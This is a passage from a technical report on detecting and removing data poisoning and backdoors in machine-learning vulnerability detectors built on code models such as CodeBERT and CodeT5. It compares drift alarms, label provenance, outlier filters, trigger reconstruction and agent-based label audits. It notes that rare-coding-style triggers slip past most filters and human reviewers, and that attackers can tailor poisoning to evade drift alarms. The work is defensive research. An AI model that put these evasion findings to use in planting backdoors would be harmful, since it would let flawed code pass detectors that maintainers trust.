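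One drift detector learns a compressed model of the data and measures how badly that model reconstructs new examples. It gives less weight to extreme examples and can ignore individual inputs that look corrupted. With this detector, accuracy did not fall sharply on any of the data streams tested, even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the new alarm can recognise an attack, because it measured the tree's accuracy and did not check whether each signal had the right cause. The design also assumes that poisoned examples are a small part of the data and that real drift becomes more common over time. Slow poisoning might not fit those assumptions.

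Counting alarms is a poor way to look for poisoning. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) flipped labels in intrusion-detection data for networks of connected devices and recorded how often a standard alarm went off.

| Model | Labels flipped | Accuracy | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | None | 89.8% | 0 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 40% | 19.1% | 15 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 100% | 5.8% | 10 |
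| Hoeffding Tree | None | 94.2% | 13 |
| Hoeffding Tree | 40% | 94.2% | 13 |
| Hoeffding Tree | 100% | 5.8% | 10 |

The first model's alarms appeared with the attack, but the stronger attack set off fewer. The second model set off 13 alarms on clean data and 13 with 40% of the labels flipped. In both cases, its precision, recall and F1 exactly match those of a program that always chooses the most common class. It had apparently learned nothing that flipping the labels could damage, so its alarms are not evidence of drift or poisoning.

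Other alarms look for unusual inputs instead of errors, and these can sometimes expose a backdoor. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested malware classifiers whose owners send the most unusual programs to a human analyst, usually 500 at a time. The attacker added a trigger to harmless programs and put them in the training data, still correctly labeled "harmless". The attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled malware with the trigger harmless and that malware was not sent to the analyst.

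Adding more poisoned programs either slightly helped attacks on the classifier alone or made little difference to them, but it sometimes lowered the success rate of attacks on the classifier and the alarm together. The alarm compresses each program into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the program from that list. When it had to distinguish many similar poisoned programs, it couldn't fit them all near the typical harmless program, so it placed everything with the trigger further away. In one test, the average distance doubled as the number of poisoned programs rose from 100 to 1,000. The effect was weaker or absent in some tests with a larger alarm model, so a defender can't rely on it. The alarm doesn't identify an attack by itself, but it flags suspicious programs for a person who might.

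An attacker who understands a drift alarm may be able to avoid it. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) shows that common alarms miss drift that follows certain patterns. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked models that an AI agent uses to predict the results of its actions when planning. They kept the model's prediction error on the poisoned data close to its normal level, and the data passed the checks for sudden changes that they tried. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), most alarms are designed as if drift were unrelated to the model in use, whereas an attacker tailors changes to that model.

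Nobody appears to have tested drift alarms on a poisoned vulnerability detector. Alarms that count errors would be particularly hard to use, because they require the right answer soon after each prediction, and a missed flaw may stay undiscovered for years.

### Comparing two models on two test sets

A maintainer can learn more by keeping an old version of the detector and its trusted test set. After an update, they build a second trusted test set from recent code and run the old and updated versions on both sets. The recall figures below are invented for illustration.

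| What happened | Old model, old code | Old model, new code | New model, old code | New model, new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 80% | 65% | 79% | 77% |
| Drift and broad poisoning | 80% | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| Drift and forgetting | 80% | 65% | 68% | 77% |
| Drift and a backdoor | 80% | 65% | 79% | 77% |

The old model is the same in every row, so its fall from 80% to 65% must come from the new code being harder for it, not from the update. With drift only, retraining recovers most of the loss and barely hurts performance on old code. Broad poisoning makes the new model worse than the old one on both test sets, while forgetting makes it worse only on old code.

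Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a similar comparison for machine-learning models in general. Applied to recall, with R(m, t) as the recall of model m on test set t, the idea is

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(old, new) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(old, new)]

The first bracket is the effect of the changed code on a fixed model, and the second is the effect of the update on new code. With drift only, the changed code lowers detection by 15 points and the update raises it by 12, for a total of −3. With broad poisoning, the changed code also lowers detection by 15 points, but the update, which should have raised it, lowers it by another 7, for a total of −22.

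Forgetting and drift both give −15 and +12 in this equation. To tell them apart, the maintainer has to run the new model on old code, where the result is 68% for forgetting and 79% for drift. Anjidani and colleagues also study how replacing a model changes performance on the original data. Their method gives an upper limit on that change, but they don't consider poisoning.

Using the old test set also assumes that the correct label for an input never changes. That assumption can fail for code, because a new caller can make an unchanged function vulnerable. A maintainer should recheck the old test set's labels from time to time.

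For this comparison, the maintainer should run the old model again instead of looking up its earlier score. Its weights haven't changed, so if it scored 80% last year and scores 60% on the same functions today, the fault is probably in the surrounding software, such as the tool that prepares the code.

The test sets also have to be large enough. With 200 vulnerable functions in each, chance typically moves recall by about three points, so a 15-point gap between the two sets is very unlikely to be accidental. With only 50 functions in each, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

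The comparison can miss slow poisoning if the "old" model is always the previous one. Suppose recall on old code falls by two points at every update. On 200 vulnerable functions, that means missing four more each time, which a maintainer might reasonably ignore. After ten updates, recall has fallen from 80% to 60%. Comparing against a fixed early model would reveal the loss, provided nobody had poisoned that model too.

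The maintainer should also compare the two models' recall at their normal thresholds, and again after adjusting the thresholds so that both have the same false-positive rate. Random relabelling of vulnerable examples mostly moves the threshold without changing how the detector ranks functions. If the new model's recall on old code rises from 60% to nearly 80% after the adjustment, the update mainly made the model more reluctant to flag anything. A smaller share of vulnerable examples in the training data would have the same effect, even if every label were correct. If recall stays near 60%, the model has become worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

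### What the comparison can't settle

The rows for drift and for drift with a backdoor are identical because neither test set contains the trigger. A good result is therefore no evidence that the model is free of backdoors. To find a backdoor, the maintainer needs to search for suspicious examples or for the trigger itself.

An attack on one type of flaw can be hard to notice because it may barely lower total recall. Measuring recall separately for each type of flaw and each project can reveal the drop, though each figure is then based on fewer functions. An attack on flaws that occur mainly in old code could also look like forgetting.

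Accidental label errors can produce the same results as broad poisoning. The D2A model flagged nothing because of contradictory labels, so a maintainer comparing it with a healthy older model would have seen recall collapse on both test sets.

Test labels from the same source as the training labels can hide the effect of poisoning. Suppose a new test set contains 100 vulnerable functions, 30 of which are buffer overflows that the attacker has relabelled "safe". The poisoned detector misses all 30 overflows and finds 56 of the other 70 vulnerable functions. Its true recall is 56%, but its measured recall is 80% because only those 70 functions are still labelled "vulnerable".

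Building a trusted set of recent code is difficult even without an attacker. Measuring recall requires only confirmed flaws, but the flaws people confirm first may be the easiest for both people and the detector to find. Measuring the false-positive rate requires functions known to be safe, which are even harder to confirm.

### Finding out where the examples came from

If the comparison points to bad training data, the maintainer still has to trace the wrong labels to learn whether somebody planted them. NSA and its partners recommend keeping a signed, append-only record of where data came from and every later change to it. For a vulnerability detector, this record would link each function to its commit, the account used to write the commit, the vulnerability record that supplied the label, and the version of the collection tool.

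Records of where each label came from and when it was added can make one explanation much more likely than the other. If the wrong labels come from hundreds of unrelated projects and all appeared when the team changed its collection tool, the tool is probably at fault. If they come from a few new accounts and the mislabelled functions share an unusual pattern that serves no purpose in the program, an attack is more likely.

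Research on tracing poisoning attacks to their source has mostly concerned systems other than vulnerability detectors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) covers models that many participants train together without sharing their data. Its method scores each participant's influence. Attackers score high, but so do some honest participants, so the method needs a second score to separate them. A maintainer of a vulnerability detector should likewise be careful about blaming whichever contributor supplied the most influential examples.

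Tracing may identify an account without revealing what its owner intended, and the curl developers could establish neither the account nor the intent behind their false record. A team doesn't always need to know the intent to repair its detector. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026), which also concerns jointly trained models, proposes leaving a participant out of a training round if their data has drifted too far, whether the cause is an attack or a labelling mistake.

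Intent matters more for what the team does afterwards. After an honest mistake, correcting the labels and retraining may be enough. An attacker who planted wrong labels may also have planted a backdoor and may already have put vulnerable code into the project, so the team would have to search for both.

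## Can poisoned examples be found and removed?

A team that suspects poisoning can filter its training data, clean code before passing it to the detector, repair the trained detector, or check the labels. Published defences work well when every poisoned function contains the same trigger, but much worse when the trigger varies or looks like ordinary code. Most also discard unpoisoned examples.

### Outliers inside the model

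A model such as CodeBERT turns a function into a vector, a long list of numbers, which its last layer then classifies. A backdoored model labels triggered functions as safe because of the trigger and other functions as safe because of their ordinary code, so the triggered functions may have unusual vectors. Two widely used defences, spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for these unusual vectors after the developer has trained a model on the suspect data.

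Spectral signatures finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most. If hᵢ is the vector of function i and h̄ is the average vector, the function's score is

((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

and the developer removes the functions with the highest scores. Activation clustering sorts functions with the same label into groups with similar vectors, and treats a group that stands apart as suspicious. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining functions.

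Ye and colleagues tested both methods along with two newer ones, BadActs and DAN, which look for examples that produce different internal values in the model than clean examples do. They poisoned 10% of the data. The table gives the average over the four methods.

| Trigger | Poisoned examples found, CodeT5 | Clean examples flagged, CodeT5 | Poisoned examples found, StarCoder | Clean examples flagged, StarCoder |
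|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names adapted to each function | 66.3% | 1.9% | 58.4% | 4.2% |
| The same fragment added to names | 64.4% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 9.0% |
| The same dead code each time | 52.1% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 3.3% |
| Rare coding style | 18.4% | 8.7% | 21.1% | 9.8% |

These filters barely help against rare coding styles. In a set of 1,000 functions with 100 poisoned, the average CodeT5 defence would flag 18 poisoned functions and 79 clean ones. Removing all 97 would lower the poisoned share from 10% to 9.1%. In Devign's training set, about 1,780 poisoned functions would remain, and 1,093 were enough for a 93% attack success rate on CodeBERT.

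People also had trouble spotting triggers based on a rare coding style. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out the poisoned examples, about a quarter of the total, and took a majority vote in each group. The groups found 92% and 100% of the examples with dead code, but only 42% and 50% of those with a rare style. Most of the examples they marked as having a poisoned style were clean.

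In *CodePurify*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often attacks still succeed after the developer filters the data and retrains. They planted four backdoors, three based on dead code and one on a renamed identifier, at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. The table shows the average attack success rate and includes their own defence, CodePurify, which works differently.

| Defence | Devign, CodeBERT | Devign, CodeT5 | Clone detection, CodeBERT | Clone detection, CodeT5 |
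|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Spectral signatures | 65.5% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Activation clustering | 69.4% | 84.6% | 91.0% | 80.7% |
| CodePurify | 44.2% | 4.3% | 18.0% | 16.9% |

These rates are harder to interpret on Devign than on clone detection. On Devign, they count every vulnerable function that the model labels safe when the trigger is present, and Lee and colleagues found that a clean CodeBERT labels 51% to 63% of those functions safe anyway. A rate of 65.5% could therefore mean that the backdoor is almost gone. On clone detection, a clean CodeBERT makes this kind of mistake on only about 8% of pairs, and the attack still worked every time after filtering with spectral signatures.

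Filtering can also damage the detector. After filtering with activation clustering, CodeBERT's accuracy on clean Devign functions fell from 62.5% to 57.4%. This 5.1-point drop is more than half of the detector's lead over a program that labels every function safe.

### Tokens with too much influence

Li and colleagues built a defence called CodeDetector alongside their CodePoisoner attacks. It searches for the trigger by training a model on the suspect data, then using integrated gradients to find the tokens that most affect the model's predictions. This technique moves step by step from a blank input to the real function and adds up how strongly each token affects the prediction at each step.

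An influential token isn't necessarily a trigger, since a call to `strcpy` may be a good reason to flag a function. CodeDetector therefore tests how much harm each token does. If the model's performance is p on ordinary test code and pᵢ after the addition of token i, the token counts as a trigger when

(p − pᵢ) / p ≥ t

for a threshold t that the developer chooses. The developer then removes every training example that contains the token.

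Li and colleagues tested CodeDetector on datasets in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that CodeDetector found, and precision is the share of removed examples that were poisoned.

| Trigger | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed identifier | 100% | 89.4% |
| Rewritten constant | 100% | 86.6% |
| Dead code | 100% | 73.5% |
| Generated snippet | 40.8% | 37.7% |

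CodeDetector removes clean examples because a model splits an invented name into fragments, and CodeDetector finds those fragments instead of the whole trigger. A fragment such as `init` also appears in plenty of clean code. Based on the figures for dead code, removing all 437 poisoned functions from a training set the size of Devign's would also remove about 160 clean ones.

Generated snippets have no single token to find, so CodeDetector picks up words that the language model tends to use. In a training set the size of Devign's, it would remove about 180 poisoned functions and 295 clean ones, leaving nearly 260 poisoned functions. Fewer poisoned functions than that were enough for a nearly perfect attack with a fixed trigger.

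On a weak detector, recall is a better measure than accuracy for finding triggers. If a trigger makes CodeBERT label every function in Devign as not vulnerable, its recall falls to zero, but its accuracy falls only from about 63% to 54%, a relative drop of 14%. Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 for the relative drop, and at 0.2 a developer who measured accuracy on Devign would miss even a perfect trigger.

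A classifier can also learn to recognise poisoned code from known attacks, but new attacks may get past it. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, trained one on code altered by four methods and reached 93.5% accuracy. When they left each method out of the training data in turn, accuracy on the unseen method stayed above 92% for three of them but was 60.9% for the fourth. Three of the four methods come from research on how to mislead models that are already trained, so the test provides little evidence about detecting backdoor triggers.

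### Cleaning the code instead

CodePurify leaves the training data alone and cleans each function before the detector classifies it. It hides one identifier or statement at a time and records how much the detector's confidence changes. In clean code, many parts usually matter a little. With a backdoor, the trigger matters far more than anything else. Mu and colleagues turn the changes into shares Pᵢ that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy,

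H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

which is low when one part dominates. If H is below a threshold, CodePurify replaces the dominant part with something that a language model considers normal in that place. A developer can set the threshold using clean functions, and most of those then go through unchanged. Accuracy on Devign fell by only 0.2 points for CodeBERT and 1.0 for CodeT5.

CodePurify's 4.3% on Devign with CodeT5 looks suspiciously low. It means the detector flagged 96% of the vulnerable functions after cleaning, although its accuracy on clean code is only about 60%. A likely explanation is that CodePurify replaces whichever part of the code affects the prediction most, which can change a weak detector's prediction from "safe" to "vulnerable" whether or not that part is the trigger. The clone-detection rates of 17% to 18% are more believable and still a large improvement.

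Another option is to rewrite all code in one style, so that a rare style no longer stands out. Ye and colleagues found that the result depends on which style the developer imposes. They used one rare style as the trigger in 5% of Devign's training data:

| Style imposed on all code | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| An alternative to the trigger style | 7.2% |
| A style for a different part of the language | 89.0% |
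| The trigger style itself | 99.2% |

A developer wouldn't know which style the attacker had chosen, but attackers prefer rare styles, so imposing the most common option for every construct should usually avoid the last row. It is harder to cover every construct an attacker could use. Ye and colleagues mention language features and textbook constructs that are missing from their own list of patterns. They consider the approach impractical.

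Standardising only part of a combined trigger may not help either. One backdoor that combined an increment style with a second style succeeded 81% of the time on average. Its success rate fell only to 80% without the increment style, but to 27% without the second style.

A language model can rewrite code without a list of patterns. Ye and colleagues had ten models rewrite 100 poisoned examples of each kind in a standard style. This disrupted 78% to 100% of the older triggers but only 48% to 77% of the style triggers, and larger models weren't consistently better. All ten models are now old, so current ones may do better.

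Ye and colleagues also think this is too expensive for collections of millions of examples, though Devign is far smaller. A bigger worry for vulnerability detection is that the model might fix the flaw while tidying the code, making a correct "vulnerable" label wrong. Hort and colleagues found that even simple edits can change the code's behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor from a trained detector

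A team that can't find the poisoned examples may still be able to repair the model. EliBadCode, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, first tries to reconstruct the trigger:

1. List the tokens that could form part of a name in the programming language.
2. Put a random sequence of five tokens into the names in a few clean functions.
3. Replace tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that push the model hardest towards one label.
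4. Repeat for the other label. A backdoored model is much easier to push towards the attacker's label.
5. Drop any token whose removal makes little difference.

The developer then trains the model further on clean functions, a fifth of which contain the reconstructed trigger, so that it stops associating the trigger with "safe". The table shows the results on Devign, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder.

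| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed function | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.7 points |
| Fragment added to names | 99.8% | 2.6% | 1.2 points |
| Variable names adapted to each function | 95.9% | 10.3% | 0.6 points |

The abstract gives the average accuracy loss in the second row as 0.01%, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results and may be a fraction written as a percentage.

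If the repaired models simply ignored the trigger, these success rates would be higher, because the models would still miss many vulnerable functions. Instead, they seem to have learned to treat the trigger as a sign of vulnerable code. This is harmless when the trigger is an invented name, and it may even expose the attacker's code. But if the reconstructed trigger contained a common word, the models could wrongly flag safe functions that use that word.

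The method targets triggers in names, so it may miss triggers that use dead code or a coding style. It also doesn't change the training data. A team that later retrains from the public CodeBERT on the same data would plant the backdoor again, unless it first searches the data for the reconstructed trigger and removes the functions that contain it.

### Testing the labels by running the code

All of these defences depend on how a model responds to poisoned code. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) instead checks "vulnerable" labels by trying to trigger the flaw. An AI agent (Claude Opus 5.0 in the study) rebuilds the program as it was before and after the fixing commit, looks for an input that makes the labelled function fail, and runs that input on both versions.

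One example is a fix to the compression library zstd that changed four functions. Big-Vul labels all four "vulnerable". The agent made one of them write a byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and the same input did no harm in the repaired version. In the other three, the fix had only added logging statements, so the agent changed their labels to "safe".

Failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that a function is safe. The agent could therefore change a label only if it had run the disputed lines under a relevant attack and could explain from the source code why the original label was wrong. Other failures stayed undecided. Zhang and Chen audited every function labelled "vulnerable" in three datasets:

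| Dataset | Functions | Confirmed | Corrected to "safe" | Undecided or not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 10,900 | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92.2% | 1.4% | 6.3% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |

They reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions without seeing its answers, and agreed with at least 90% of each kind of decision in every dataset. On Big-Vul, the agent agreed with Risse's team on 77% of functions, the same rate as between two groups of human reviewers.

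Correcting the labels lowered the measured F1 of all five detectors tested on Big-Vul and DiverseVul, although the detectors had not changed. Retraining on the corrected labels then raised F1 for four of the five on each dataset. The gain on Big-Vul depends on the functions whose labels changed, which makes it less convincing. The last two columns of the table below exclude those functions from the test.

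| Detector, F1 on Big-Vul | Original labels | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, retrained | Without changed functions | Without changed functions, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.5% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| LineVul | 85.5% | 59.4% | 66.5% | 78.5% | 71.5% |
| DeepDFA | 67.8% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| Devign's model | 27.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% | 24.6% | 24.0% |
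| ReVeal | 33.4% | 22.3% | 19.8% | 24.2% | 20.3% |

On Big-Vul, retraining mainly made the detectors stop flagging functions like the three in zstd, and four of the five got slightly or clearly worse on everything else. On DiverseVul, four detectors improved on both tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

VulValidate should work well against false vulnerability records, because an agent can't trigger a flaw that doesn't exist. It is less useful against attacks that make a detector miss flaws, since those attacks plant false "safe" labels and the audit covered only functions labelled "vulnerable". A simpler check for contradictory labels showed that about 10% of the distinct functions labelled "vulnerable" also appeared somewhere in the three datasets with the label "safe".

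The audit took about 20 minutes and cost roughly $1.70 per function, or $60,000 in total. At that price, checking the 330,492 "safe" functions in DiverseVul would cost about $550,000. It would also be harder, because there is no fixing commit to show the agent where to look. A team could more realistically have an agent review only the new "safe" examples, or only those from unfamiliar accounts. Nobody appears to have tested this on deliberately planted labels.

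### Comparing labels with similar examples

Another way to check a label is to compare it with the labels of similar examples. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on images poisoned with FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels. Their simplest check finds an image's 20 nearest neighbours and counts how many have a different label.

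How well the check worked depended on which model measured the similarity. Its score is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one attack, which made dogs pass as cats, the check scored 0.546 with a model trained on the poisoned labels, because that model had already learned to place the mislabelled images among the images of their false class. The check scored 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on those labels.

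A similar check, which compares each image with the average of its class, removed far fewer clean images than older defences. In an attack on pictures of trucks, it caught 90% of the flipped labels and removed 69 clean images. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and a related method called SPECTRE each removed between 8,555 and 11,145 clean images. Retraining after the new check cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. In the harder attack on pictures of dogs, the success rate fell only from 94.7% to 24.3%.

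The detection method with the better score didn't always produce a safer model. Confident learning, which Gong and Massacci tried on vulnerability labels, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average check in the dog attack (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods removed the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after confident learning and 26% after the class-average check. AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a developer removes only the examples at the top. When the attacker knew about the class-average check, it found only 1.4% of the changed labels.

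This approach may not transfer well to vulnerability detection. A developer could compare functions using the public CodeBERT, which has not learned from the suspect labels, but a vulnerable function often looks most like its own repaired version, whereas a dog looks like other dogs. For example, the functions before and after the Linux fix that added a single asterisk are nearly identical but correctly have opposite labels, so a neighbour check would treat both as suspicious.

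### Tracing an attack after it happens

After an attack succeeds, its harmful output can help locate the poisoned data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this for code completion models. A user reports an unsafe completion, and a language model summarises what makes it unsafe. CodeTracer then finds the 500 training files most similar to the unsafe code, and the language model checks which of them contain the same behaviour.

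In most tests, 20 poisoned files were hidden among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the files it identified cut attack success to 3% or less. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, and against attackers who padded their code or added misleading comments. Scanning for known flaws, clustering, and asking a language model to spot poisoned code were ineffective in the same study.

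CodeTracer has a false-positive rate that rounds to zero, but in one test it flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three unsafe patterns in the study are common in honest code, so a low rate means little unless the clean files tested include those patterns. Losing clean files with those patterns may not matter much if they would train the model to produce unsafe code anyway. The tool also relies on honest reports, and Gao and colleagues suggest having a person check each one.

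Poisoned examples would be harder to trace for a vulnerability detector. CodeTracer can search for the unsafe code that a poisoned completion contains, but a poisoned detector outputs only "safe". The team would have to start from the vulnerable function that passed, and a search for similar flaws could miss the poisoned examples because they share a trigger with that function rather than a flaw. Removing parts of the function until the detector flags it, much as CodePurify does, might reveal the trigger to search for.

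### The need for trusted examples

Several of these defences need examples that somebody has already checked. EliBadCode uses 30 clean functions for each label to reconstruct the trigger, and clean data equal to 10% of the training set to remove it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, list image defences that assume between 100 and 10,000 verified examples, and cite an experiment in which five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned.

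A team can't assume that a random sample of its own data is clean. If 2% of the functions are poisoned, a sample of 60 has a 70% chance of containing at least one. Nobody seems to have measured how much a single poisoned function would affect EliBadCode. The team could start with functions that VulValidate has confirmed as vulnerable, but it would still need functions whose "safe" labels it can trust.

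Known poisoned examples can also help find others. Han and colleagues compare each training image with a few that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. In tests of attacks aimed at one particular image, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. A team that discovers a few planted functions should therefore keep copies of them.

### Why a filter can make drift worse

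An outlier filter flags unusual functions whether or not they are poisoned, and clean new code is often unusual. In the CodeBERT experiment by Ievtushenko and colleagues, code from 2024 was farther from the training data than any other group. A filter may therefore discard the examples that a detector most needs to keep up with drift.

Suppose a team has 20,000 older functions and adds 1,000 from a new project. Its filter removes the most unusual 5%, or 1,050 functions. If half of the new functions are among them, the team loses 500 of its 1,000 new examples but less than 3% of the old ones, so tests on old code would show almost no harm. The filter could also remove rare but legitimate coding styles. A style found in 0.5% of Devign's training functions appears in only 109 of them, and removing them all would leave the detector with no examples of that style.

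Looking for patterns linked to one label would be better. If an attacker adds 219 poisoned functions in a style found in 0.5% of Devign's clean functions, the formula for triggers shows that the share of functions in that style labelled "vulnerable" falls from 46% to 15%, far too large a drop to be chance. A style not used for poisoning would normally pass this test, however rare it was.

Harmless new code can also fail a test for features that appear almost only in functions labelled "safe". If a project introduced a helper function last month, only recent code calls it, and people have had little time to find flaws in that code. Nearly every function that calls the helper will therefore be labelled "safe", as it would be if the helper were a backdoor trigger. A team can set these functions aside and check who contributed them. It can't establish that they are harmless by training with and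 without them and comparing recall, because a backdoor often leaves recall unchanged.

If the trigger pattern has a harmless equivalent, the team could substitute that and keep the new functions. This would break the link between the trigger and the label. Any false labels would remain, but 219 of them among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable training examples would raise the detector's threshold only from 0.50 to 0.51, unless they all concerned the same kind of flaw.
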